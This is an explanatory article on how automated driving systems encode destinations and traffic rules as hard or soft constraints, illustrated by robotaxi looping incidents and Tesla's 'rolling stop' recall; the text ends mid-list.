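# Can a self-driving car leave its route or break traffic rules? Hard constraints in automated driving and what it takes to trust them

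## How a self-driving car is given a destination and rules

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates, brakes and watches the traffic for some or all of a trip. A few companies run such cars as taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. One of them, Google's sister company Waymo, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver.

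A self-driving car's software stores its destination and the traffic rules in quite different ways. People often assume that programmers built in both as strict constraints, so the car cannot go anywhere else or break a rule. Checking this assumption requires looking at how each is stored.

### Automated or autonomous

Engineers take much of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, publishes it. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, two of which matter here.

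At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures, so a passenger may sleep. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that the beta version of its Full Self-Driving was Level 2, according to *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a Q&A from Wisconsin's transport department. A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level, so the label "Level 4" is not evidence that a car obeys the law.

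For Levels 3 to 5, the standard uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that can together do all the driving on a sustained basis. The set conditions are the system's operational design domain, which covers the places, roads, weather and times in which its maker designed it to drive. One of the standard's examples is a truck that may run only by day, and only on particular roads between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. A Level 4 system should enforce such limits itself. These limits restrict where a car can go, which may be one source of the popular assumption, but they do not set its destination within the permitted area.

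SAE International rejects the everyday term "autonomous" for these cars, partly because autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance. Even the most advanced automated driving system (ADS) runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands. An automated car does not choose its own goals, so its arrival at the wrong place does not mean that it decided to go there.

J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task and leaves it to the user, who need not be the passenger. In a taxi fleet, the company's dispatching software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, for purposes the company has set. An empty robotaxi can therefore be following an instruction when it drives to a place no passenger named.

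### One trip, from the request to the wheels

When a passenger orders a ride to a railway station, most self-driving systems plan the trip in layers, each passing its result to the next. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the widely adopted sequence as route planning, then behaviour planning, then trajectory planning. Companies keep most of their code private, but the public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, explains what each layer does.

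The software first needs a destination such as "railway station" as a position on the map and the direction the car should face there. It then searches for a route through a network of lanes, each with a weight such as its length. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method, works outward from the car's position and always extends the path with the lowest total weight so far, until it reaches the goal. The A* algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining distance to each path's total, so it spends less effort on roads that lead the wrong way. Autoware passes on the resulting route as a sequence of lane numbers from the starting point to the destination.

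Autoware's *Mission Planner*, the module that does this search, uses a static map and ignores other vehicles and any road works that block a lane. It keeps the route until it receives a new goal or new checkpoints.

The destination is stored data. The lower layers of the driving software follow the list of lanes and do not check each movement against the passenger's wishes. Any person or program authorized to change the destination can send the car somewhere else, and the car will follow the new list just as exactly.

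A self-driving car can change its route during a trip while keeping the same destination. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Although the lanes beside it may be clear, a vision-language model (a neural network trained on both images and text) can supply a signal that prompts the car to take a different route or turn around.

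While the car moves, perception software turns sensor data into a description of the road, the signs and the other road users. On a Waymo car, lidar measures shapes with laser light, radar tracks speeds, and cameras detect street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Prediction software then estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether a cyclist is about to pull out.

The planner uses that picture to decide whether to follow, yield, change lane or stop. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey of the research, describes a design in which the software picks a target position and speed about five seconds ahead. This target is a point in a lane, not a destination such as the railway station. The software then computes a trajectory, the exact path and speed that will bring the car to the target within the limits of its steering and brakes. Finally, the controller compares the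 actual speed and steering angle with the planned ones and keeps correcting the difference, as *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) explains.

Some developers merge most of these layers into a single neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory. The route can still come from outside the network. For example, a Waymo research model of this kind receives ordinary routing guidance, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk.

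### Where a traffic rule can enter

A destination has one home in the software. A traffic rule can have several, and the word "programmed" covers all of them.

A traffic rule can be stored in the map. Autoware attaches a "regulatory element" to a lane, a record that links the lane to its traffic light and stop line. The map gives the car the positions of both in advance, so the perception system only has to detect the light's colour. A one-way street is simpler because the map has no link in the forbidden direction for the route search to follow. These rules are reliable only if the map is up to date. Waymo uses its maps as one input among several, which frees the onboard computer to concentrate its processing on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

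Developers can also write the rule into the planner as an explicit instruction. In Autoware's *Traffic Light* module, the conditions for stopping and going are written in a form that people can read and change. This is probably what most people imagine when they say a car is programmed to stop at red. According to the module's documentation, the result depends greatly on the accuracy of detection and perception. If the camera software reports a red light as green, the rule will not stop the car, even if it is written correctly.

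A third possibility is a separate checker that inspects each trajectory before the car carries it out. Waymo has one, which it describes as a "hard backstop" that tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, explained the need for it by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Of the systems in commercial service, this checker comes closest to the strict constraint that people commonly assume. But Waymo also says it is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. So the limits may be hard even though the judgement of whether a plan breaks them is partly learned. Neither of Waymo's two posts lists which laws the checker covers. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a comparable step that triggers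 an emergency response or generates another path when a trajectory is unsuitable.

Finally, a self-driving car can be taught a rule through training. Waymo's software practises in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for what it does. A penalty for running red lights makes the software run them less often, but doesn't add a line of code forbidding it. The software learns only a tendency, spread over the numerical weights of a neural network, and engineers have to test whether that tendency holds at unfamiliar junctions.

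### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must meet, regardless of the effect on other aims. A plan can break a soft constraint, but doing so adds a penalty, which other aims can outweigh.

Say that the car on its way to the station comes up behind a stopped truck, on a road whose centre line is solid, so that the law forbids crossing it. The planner gives each minute of waiting a cost of 10 points and gives crossing the line a cost of 50. If it expects to wait T minutes, the two plans compare like this:

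- wait: 10 × T points
- cross: 50 points

Crossing has the lower penalty when 10 × T is more than 50, that is, when the forecast wait is longer than five minutes. If the planner forecasts three minutes, waiting adds 30 points and the car stays. If it forecasts eight, waiting adds 80 points and the car crosses the line, provided the other lane is clear. The car then breaks a traffic rule without any malfunction, because its programmers set the penalty for crossing at only 50 points. If the penalty were 500 points, the car would stay for any forecast wait of up to fifty minutes.

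The five minutes are a forecast of the delay ahead, not time already spent waiting. A planner that considers only future delay and keeps forecasting "three more minutes" can wait behind the truck for an hour without reaching the threshold.

If the line is instead a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that crosses it before comparing costs, however long the car has waited. The car stays behind the truck until the truck leaves, unless the programmers have written an exception (for example, for a lasting obstruction with a clear view ahead) or the car can call for help. An exception needs its own conditions, and the software must then determine whether the truck is an obstruction or the end of a queue.

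Working planners combine hard constraints with penalties. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) treats traffic lights, no-passing rules and right of way as hard constraints by removing the blocked space from the area where the car may drive. It puts a high penalty on breaking the safe distance to the car in front. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions* (2016) prevented a simulated driver from choosing a lane change whenever another car was alongside, which eliminated bad manoeuvres better than penalties did.

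In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) simulated almost exactly the case of the truck. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, their car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue, so together they formed a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. With soft constraints, the car went around the obstacle, using the other lane where passing was allowed or the shoulder where that was safer. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, describes experiments on such choices with a vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

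In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton favoured treating collision avoidance as a strict rule and traffic laws as costs to be weighed. They argued that human drivers already treat many of those laws as guidelines, and that a car that does not may hold up traffic and lose public acceptance. Gerdes takes a stricter line in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, arguing that people hold these vehicles to account by requiring them to obey the law, and that a car may break the law only to avoid a collision, not to avoid a delay behind a truck. Gerdes adds that parts of the industry do not accept this, and has also described a drawback of strictness. A law-abiding car that meets an illegally parked one beside double lines "might just sit there", in the words of Inside Science.

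### When no plan meets every constraint

The car behind the truck always has one lawful plan, which is to stay where it is, but in some situations there is none. If a driver cuts in illegally and leaves a gap shorter than the rule requires, every plan starts with a violation. A planner that treats following distance as a hard constraint then returns no plan, just when the car urgently needs one. For this reason, the 2023 planner with the deleted spaces treats following distance as a penalty.

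Gerdes and Thornton give another case, in which crossing a double yellow line is the only way to avoid a crash. They also point out that the more constraints a programmer adds, the more often the car will meet a situation where it has to break one.

The common remedy is a slack variable, a number *s* that measures how far a plan breaks the rule. Instead of demanding a breach of zero, the planner minimises

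ordinary cost + M × *s*

where M is a very high price. As long as some plan keeps the rule, a large enough M holds *s* at zero and the constraint behaves like a hard one. When no such plan exists, the planner accepts the least costly breach, and different prices for different rules settle which of them gives way first.

How large the penalty for breaking a rule must be depends on the other terms in the sum. In the truck example, no fixed penalty is large enough if the forecast wait can grow without limit. Engineers also cannot simply pick an enormous penalty, because terms that differ by orders of magnitude can make the calculation unstable and produce abrupt or extreme steering. So when a developer reports that a rule is "a constraint" in the software, the software may well still let the car break that rule as a last resort, with a penalty.

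The car can also end the trip before reaching its destination. J3016 calls the outcome a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this state without human help. It may drive to the shoulder, return to a depot, or stop in the lane. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances, and a car stopped in a live traffic lane may still block traffic or break a rule against stopping there.

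A person elsewhere can also help a driverless car continue by giving it information or advice. This is called remote assistance. The assistant does not steer or brake; J3016 treats someone who does as a remote driver, which is a separate role. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced road works. Choosing a new destination is part of dispatching rather than remote assistance, though the same person may do both.

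A remote assistant might see that the truck's driver is unloading furniture and suggest that the car behind it take a path across the solid line. The car can take that path only if its designers let an assistant's path override the constraint. If they did, the line is still a hard constraint for the planner, but the company allows exceptions, and whether the car obeys the law depends partly on the assistant's judgement. The industry has begun to treat that judgement as something to train and measure. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has published guidance on how companies should qualify and assess their remote assistants.

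### The assumption as an argument

Self-driving cars can be programmed to break traffic rules. Google had programmed its cars to exceed the posted speed limit where that was safer, as Gerdes and Thornton noted from press coverage of 2014. Even so, Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reported that "They obey the law all the time, as in, without exception." Wisconsin DOT also tells the public that "of course, they don't break traffic laws", but in its next answer it expects only that they will "generally" drive no faster than the speed limit.

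The idea that a self-driving car cannot break traffic rules is partly true, since a programmer can encode a double yellow line so that no permitted plan crosses it. The idea appeals because people who run red lights are often drunk, distracted or in a hurry, and a computer is none of these. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), most people imagine getting in, entering a destination and taking a nap, but a nap is sensible only if the car is bound to do as it should.

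To get from there to "the car will never cross a double yellow line" takes an argument with five steps:

1. The rule is written completely, with its conditions and exceptions.
2. The car perceives the facts that trigger the rule.
3. The rule outranks every competing aim.
4. The planner always obeys the rule.
5. Nobody has falsified the inputs.

The conclusion follows if all five hold. If any fails, the constraint no longer guarantees that the car will behave lawfully, though on most days it still will.

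People who rely on the assumption tend to think of the third step, since "strict" seems to describe a rule's rank. The truck shows how that step can fail by design. It also shows the first step failing, because a rule without an exception for obstructions leaves the car stuck. Autoware's developers acknowledge a weakness at the second step in their traffic-light module. The fifth step differs from the second because it can fail even when the sensors and receivers work perfectly, if they correctly report a sign or signal that somebody has forged.

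The fourth step matters because code contains errors, and a planner that learned the rule from examples may still break it occasionally. When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect of this kind, it usually issues a recall, which is a filing with the federal road safety regulator that names the defect and the remedy. The remedy for a software defect is often an over-the-air update, so a recall does not necessarily mean that the cars were taken off the road. It is a formal record that the software did not do what it should have done.

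The same five steps apply to the destination, where the rule is "drive to the place the passenger asked for". The first step matters most here because the software has only the stored goal to go by. If that goal is wrong, the car can satisfy its constraint to the metre and still take the passenger to the wrong place.

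## Rides that did not go where the passenger asked

On 9 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi picked up Mike Johns, a Los Angeles technology entrepreneur, in Scottsdale, Arizona, to take him to Phoenix's airport. Near the pickup point, it circled a parking lot eight times, by Johns's count. As far as anyone has reported, the car had the right destination stored throughout, but it made no progress towards it for about five minutes.

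### Eight laps in Scottsdale

Johns filmed part of the ride and told Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, that he first suspected a friend's prank. *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* (Bacon) reports that he was getting dizzy by the fourth lap. He had not called for help, but a notification had alerted Waymo, and a support agent told him through the car's speakers that the car might have a "routing issue". Johns asked whether someone had hacked it.

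The agent said she could not control the car herself and asked Johns to open the Waymo app. According to Carscoops, she directed him to the app's "My Trips" button, presumably to pause the ride. He objected that Waymo should not need his phone to take over its own car. She then said she was trying to pull the car over, and two screens in the cabin showed that the car was pausing the ride and looking for a place to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) reports that she seemed to struggle to stop the car.

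Her two statements can both be true, because an agent who cannot steer the car may still be able to send it a request to pull over. The car's own planner then has to find a spot and drive there, so a fault in the planner could interfere with the request meant to end the loop.

Accounts differ on who fixed the problem. KTRK-TV's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) says Johns worked out a fix himself. CarSifu's *Tech worker says his self-driving Waymo kept going round in circles*, which draws on a Road & Track report, credits the operator. Johns suspected he had been talking to a bot, but the CarSifu article includes Waymo's reply that trained humans staff its rider support. After the fix, the car took him to the airport, and he caught his flight. He later corrected his first post, which said he had missed it.

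NTD's *Waymo Stuck Driving in Circles, Sparks Safety Concerns* reports that Waymo said the delay lasted just over five minutes, did not charge for the ride, and said a regularly scheduled software update had fixed the problem. Ars Technica's *I’m getting dizzy* reports that Waymo did not answer when asked whether the update corrected the routing only at that location or a more general fault. Johns suspected that the airport's layout had confused the car, but Waymo told Ars Technica that the loop happened near the pickup point, which is evidence against his explanation.

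Waymo called the cause a software glitch. If that is right, the failure was at the fourth step of the assumption, which is that the planner always does what the rule requires. No public evidence suggests a failure at the fifth step, which would involve a falsified input.

### How a route search can produce a loop

The route search finds the path with the lowest total weight through a graph, the network of one-way links between points on the map. If the software classifies a link as blocked, it can remove the link or give it infinite weight, then search again.

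Waymo has not published what went wrong, so the following example is only an illustration. Its only realistic number is the 40-second lap time, which roughly matches eight laps in just over five minutes.

Suppose that traffic runs one way around an island, with point A at the west end and point B at the east end. Each has an exit to the road:

- A to B, or B to A: 20 seconds
- A to the airport by the west exit: 900 seconds
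- B to the airport by the east exit: 990 seconds

The car starts at A, and the trip goes like this:

1. The west exit costs 900 seconds. Driving to B and using the east exit costs 20 + 990 = 1,010. The software picks the west exit.
2. The sensors detect a van across the west exit. The software removes that link, which leaves only the route for 1,010 seconds, and the car drives to B.
3. The software keeps a block for just 15 seconds after the sensors lose sight of it. By the time the car reaches B, the west exit is back on the graph.
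4. From B, the east exit costs 990 seconds. Returning to A and using the west exit costs 20 + 900 = 920. The software picks the second, and the car drives back to A, where the van is still parked.

The car then repeats steps 2 to 4 until the van moves or a person intervenes. Each time, it chooses the correct route given the data it has at that moment. Every plan ends at the airport, so a checker that rejected plans with the wrong destination would pass them all. A hard constraint on the destination therefore does not guarantee arrival. Guaranteeing arrival would require a condition on the whole series of plans, such as that the remaining travel time must fall with each lap.

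One fix is to store the block for longer. If it is still stored when the car reaches B, the car leaves by the east exit and the trip takes 1,010 seconds. But the car will also keep avoiding the west exit after the van has left. A milder fix adds 30 seconds to the estimated time for the west exit each time the sensors find it blocked. The estimate for the western route from B is then 950 seconds after the first sighting, 980 after the second and 1,010 after the third, at which point the car stops choosing it. The designers could also have the software count laps and alert a person, and a monitor like this presumably produced the notification in Scottsdale.

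### A loop with a visible cause

A Tesla Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, got into a similar loop in 2025, and the passenger's video shows more of the reason. *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that traffic cones closed the exit of a busy parking lot and that the car detected this. Drivers were supposed to leave by the entrance, but to get there the car would have had to drive against the marked direction of traffic on one stretch.

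That account doesn't include an explanation from Tesla. If the markings were the obstacle, the car kept circling because the exit was coned off and the graph left out the forbidden direction, so no permitted route existed. Nothing had been lost from memory, unlike in the example. The first step of the assumption failed because the rule about direction had no exception for a temporary exit, and obeying that rule left the car stuck.

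An employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and did nothing to end the loop. The passenger, Dan Burkland, called support after the sixth lap. A second agent stopped the car about a lap later. About a minute after that, the car began moving at one or two miles per hour, and Burkland suspected that someone was steering it remotely. It resumed normal driving with new navigation guidance after five or six minutes.

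### Detours, failures to arrive, early stops and new destinations

People use "going the wrong way" to describe several different events. One is a detour, in which the car changes its route but keeps the same destination. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) reports Waymo's account of a detour in Los Angeles. The car came to a street that police vehicles had blocked, turned into an open street where other cars were driving, and then passed through an intersection where officers were making a high-risk arrest. The detour was ordinary routing, and the software evidently had no information that ruled out the open street.

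When a car fails to arrive, the reason is harder to explain, because the software may still have the right destination while the car drives away from it. In September 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, was taking an Associated Press reporter to a hotel in San Francisco. *A reporter’s trip in a driverless car named Peaches was a delight* (Liedtke, 2023) describes how the car told him to gather his things, appeared to pull over, then sped up and drove off in the opposite direction. The screen then showed he was about 20 minutes from his destination. A Cruise representative said the company had reprogrammed the car to go to the hotel. The car headed back, did the same thing again, and then stopped in the middle of a street several blocks from the hotel.

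Cruise's chief executive later told Liedtke that the company had fixed the problem, but no cause was published. Sending the destination again did not help, which suggests that the fault lay in a later step, perhaps in pulling over. To drop off a passenger, a car needs a free, legal stretch of kerb as well as an address. On a later trip with Liedtke, a Cruise car stopped at a bus stop just as a bus was trying to pull in.

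Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* relays Reggie Overton's account of a Tesla ride that failed at the start in August 2026. Overton, a self-described Tesla ambassador, got an estimate of 66 minutes to a destination 2.3 miles away, or about two miles per hour, which is slower than walking. Support called it a bug. The estimate dropped to 16 minutes for a while, but Overton says the route never changed, and the agent could not reroute the car. The group changed the destination, got out and called an Uber.

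Either the estimate was wrong or the route was extremely long. Electrek has criticised Tesla's service for its small permitted areas and its avoidance of highways. Those restrictions could explain a long route, because a least-cost search returns one when the short links are missing, but this is unconfirmed. Tesla refunded the fare after Overton's post had spread widely.

In the same article, another Tesla rider said that a Robotaxi stopped early and left him three miles from his own car because it was too late at night. The app had told him that evening that his destination exceeded the vehicle's "remaining service time". If his account is right, the operating limits took priority over the passenger's request. The designers probably intended this, but a rider who expects the car to go only to its destination would not have predicted it.

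Finally, the operating company can change the destination during a ride. In July 2026, Waymo contacted police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-olds who, police say, were drinking and shooting water beads from one of its cars. The company remotely sent the car into a parking lot, where officers searched it (Ding, 2026, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*). *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* (Stumpf) reports that Waymo and the police kept the teenagers aboard by telling them the car was having issues.

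A Waymo ride in Santa Monica cannot be placed among these. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the car took an incorrect route, allowed no human override, and left passengers to get out in the street. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and gives no cause. Without the original news report, we cannot tell whether the car had the wrong destination or a bad route to the right one.

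### Who may change the destination

California has the most detailed rules, and it revised them in 2026. *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, follows J3016 in excluding the choice of destination from the driving task. A passenger may summon a car or enter a destination without becoming its driver. A remote assistant may give the car "revised goals and/or tasks", a phrase broad enough to include a new place to stop. The draft also lists dispatching among the functions that a company's remote staff may perform.

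After a ride ends, the company's dispatch normally decides where the car goes next. At San Jose's airport, the trunk failed to open and the car drove off with passenger Di Jin's suitcase. Support told him that the car was already on its way to a depot and could not return, according to Jacobs in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage*.

Emergency officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid a location by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the location by street address or coordinates, for example. Dispatchers, police and other first responders may send these messages, which have an initial duration that they can extend. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. These rules are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which has applied since 1 July 2026, according to FindLaw's copy.

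The two-minute deadline is for issuing the order, and the cars may take longer to clear the area. California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) makes the rule sound stricter, saying that cars may not enter the zone and those inside must exit. An earlier draft did prohibit operation in the area until the agency lifted the ban. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed this definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. The final text requires the company to issue the order.

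The statute also requires a remote operator who can immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs. The company must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. These rules do less for a passenger in Johns's position. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text for commercial service, requires a two-way link between passengers and remote staff in case of a failure or danger.

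That order does set two strict limits on where a vehicle can go. A manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the approved operational design domain. Heavy driverless trucks may run only on specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. These trucks come closest to the popular idea of a machine that cannot leave its route, but officials can direct one onto a detour, and it may take an alternate route if it has to keep moving for safety, but not for commercial reasons.

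Cities use geofences for planned events too. During Fleet Week in October 2026, San Francisco's transport agency kept robotaxis out of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days and warned that trips into the area might end early, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A planner that treats the boundary of such an area as a hard constraint can't find a route to a destination inside it, so the ride must end at the edge or get a new destination. A company can also close roads to its own fleet for safety, as Waymo did with freeways in 2026.

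### How a passenger can end a ride

In the rides described here, passengers used the app, called support, entered a new destination, or waited until the car stopped and got out. None of these stops the car immediately, since the planner may take a while to find a suitable place to stop. Riders may also be unable to reach support when they most want it. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, a man whose Waymo had sped through a freeway construction zone said that no one picked up until the car had parked.

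Staff also have discretion over when to stop a car. In June 2026 a witness phoned Waymo about three boys sitting on the window ledges of a moving car. She told the Los Angeles Times that an agent said the company could stop the car if it judged there was a threat, but kept telling her it was not the right place to stop (*Kids sit in windows as Waymo travels through Westside*, 2026). The car drove on from Santa Monica into West Los Angeles. Waymo did intervene in San Mateo a few weeks later. Police there said the teenagers in the car were not locked in and could have left, though that offers very little reassurance while a car is moving.

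### Whether a car has chosen a destination of its own

None of these rides shows a car pursuing a goal that no person or company program had given it. The Cruise ride looks most like an exception because the car twice drove away from the hotel. But its screen still showed an estimated time to the reporter's destination, so the software had apparently kept that destination and failed to complete the drop-off. In San Mateo the company changed the trip, and Jin's suitcase went to Waymo's depot.

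The evidence here comes from about a dozen rides that became public because a passenger filmed them, a reporter was aboard or the police were involved. It does not come from a systematic search of incident databases. The companies' trip logs would be better evidence because they should record each change of destination and the account or program that made it. They could also help distinguish a changed destination from a false position signal, which can send a car the wrong way even when the stored destination is correct.

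## Tesla at stop signs and red lights

A car can follow its route correctly and still break the law at a junction. In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of customers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 driver-assistance system. The update added a function called "rolling stop", which Tesla's engineers had intentionally designed to let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction with a stop sign on every approach) without stopping.

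### A stop sign with seven conditions

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car rolled through only if all of these conditions held:

- The function was on in the driver's FSD settings.
- The junction ahead was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
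- Visibility was sufficient on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. People often mean this kind of exact programming when they say a car has strict rules. But American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty. The programmers had written a rule that differed from the law, which was a failure at the first of the five steps, and the software followed that rule as written, which was a success at the fourth.

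The function stayed in use for about 15 months. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss it, and decided on a recall on 20 January. The filing covers 53,822 cars and lists all of them as defective, since every car with that software had the function. The remedy was another over-the-air update that disabled the function.

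Tesla described the decision as voluntary in its filing, and said in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, a page for owners, that it had acted "proactively". The dates suggest that the regulator's questions strongly influenced the decision.

### The case for driving like a human

Tesla's seven conditions contain an argument for the function. A stop sign is meant to make drivers look and give way, so a full stop protects nobody when the road is visibly empty. Many human drivers roll through these junctions, so a driver behind may not expect the car in front to stop completely. Gerdes and Thornton made a general version of this argument in 2016.

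Quartz relays a 2024 Business Insider report in which seven current and former Tesla workers described a similarly relaxed attitude, at times, to road rules in the training of its software. Some said managers had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to follow them. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) quotes one former worker who thought the aim was for the car to drive like a human, "not a robot that's just following the rules".

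Tesla conceded in its recall filing on rolling stops that entering an all-way stop without halting "may increase the risk of collision". Recall law covers safety risks, so NHTSA did not have to wait for a crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about later behaviour, goes further and defines the alleged defect to include any response to signals, signs or lane markings that may constitute a traffic violation. Under that definition, the fact that human drivers do the same is no defence.

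There is also an engineering objection to the rolling stop, because two of the seven conditions depend on what the software detects, and it can miss a cyclist. A full stop gives the cameras more time to find the cyclist and makes the car's behaviour easy for the cyclist to predict. The rolling stop removed that protection when the software had found nothing, including when it had missed someone.

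Tesla reported that it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function, but this is limited evidence that the function was safe. If cars make N rolling stops without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3 in N, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and the filing does not give N. A human driver was also supervising each car, so a clean record would be partly due to the drivers.

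At least five workers who review Tesla's driving footage told Reuters that they routinely saw cars on FSD exceed the speed limit, and that engineers and managers gave the problem low priority, according to The Next Web (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that the European Transport Safety Council also objects to Tesla's "speed offset", a design feature that allows a margin over the posted limit, because it considers the feature contrary to United Nations and European Union rules.

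The same article covers a road test by johanna.be, a Belgian mobility organisation. Cars on FSD sped in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90 per cent of those zones, the car's screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, even when the system had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier. Many of these cars may therefore have been keeping to the wrong limit rather than using the offset to exceed the right one. That would be a failure at the second step, perceiving the facts, and a stricter speed rule would not fix it.

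### How a network learns to stop, or not to

Tesla could easily find and remove the rolling stop because it was written explicitly in the code. But according to the release notes for FSD version 12, from early 2024, Tesla has since replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips.

One way to train such a network is imitation learning. Engineers collect recordings of people driving, and the network learns to predict what the driver did in each scene. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

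loss = −Σ log p(action | scene)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the action the driver took. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to drivers' actions, whether or not those actions are legal.

Suppose the training set has 100 clips of an empty all-way stop, and the drivers rolled through in 70 of them and stopped in 30. If the network gives rolling a probability of p, its loss on these clips is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. A car that always takes the most likely action will then roll through every time, more often than the drivers it learned from. If staff delete the 70 rolling clips, the same training produces a car that stops. The staff who select the clips are in effect writing the traffic rule. Telling them to ignore "No Turn on Red" signs can affect how the car drives as much as a line of code can, but an outsider would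 find that instruction much harder to discover.

Reinforcement learning trains the network to maximise its expected score instead of imitating recorded drivers. The size of each penalty matters, as it did for the car behind the truck, but so does uncertainty about the facts. Say that running a red light loses 1,000 points and stopping loses 30 points for the delay. Low sun makes the signal hard to read, and the software estimates a probability q that it is red. Going then loses 1,000 × q points on average, so the network scores highest if it goes whenever q is below 3 per cent. Over many sunny evenings, even a network that has learned its task perfectly will run some red lights.

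A written rule such as "stop at red" has part of this problem too, because a programmer must still decide how sure the software must be that the light is green before the car may go. But that threshold is a number an inspector can read. The network may have no code that mentions red lights. The car brakes because red lights went with braking in the training examples, or because it lost points in training for going.

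Tesla argues that learning handles cases that hand-written code handles badly. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, gave the example of a large puddle that fills the car's lane. Entering the oncoming lane is normally a serious mistake, but with a clear view of an empty road it may be better than driving through the water. Elluswamy thinks that judgement is very hard to write as explicit logic. The example is a good one, and it poses the same problem as the stopped truck, except that the decision whether to cross the centre line is now made somewhere inside a neural network.

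Tesla staff still shape the cars' driving by hand. Telegraph India's *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes hundreds of workers in a Utah office who mark good and bad driving in video from customers' cars and pass problems to engineers. Jacobs's *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* reports that before the Robotaxi pilot in Austin, teams spent weeks labelling lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals in footage of particular routes. If these accounts are right, a Tesla's good behaviour at a junction in Austin is poor evidence of how it will behave at a junction where nobody did that labelling.

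### Putting written rules around a learned planner

A developer can keep the network and add a separate checker with written rules. At a traffic light it could work like this:

1. The network proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. The checker takes the position of the stop line from the map or the cameras, and the colour of the light from perception.
3. It calculates whether the car would cross the line while the light is red.
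4. If so, it rejects the trajectory and asks for another, or substitutes one that brakes.

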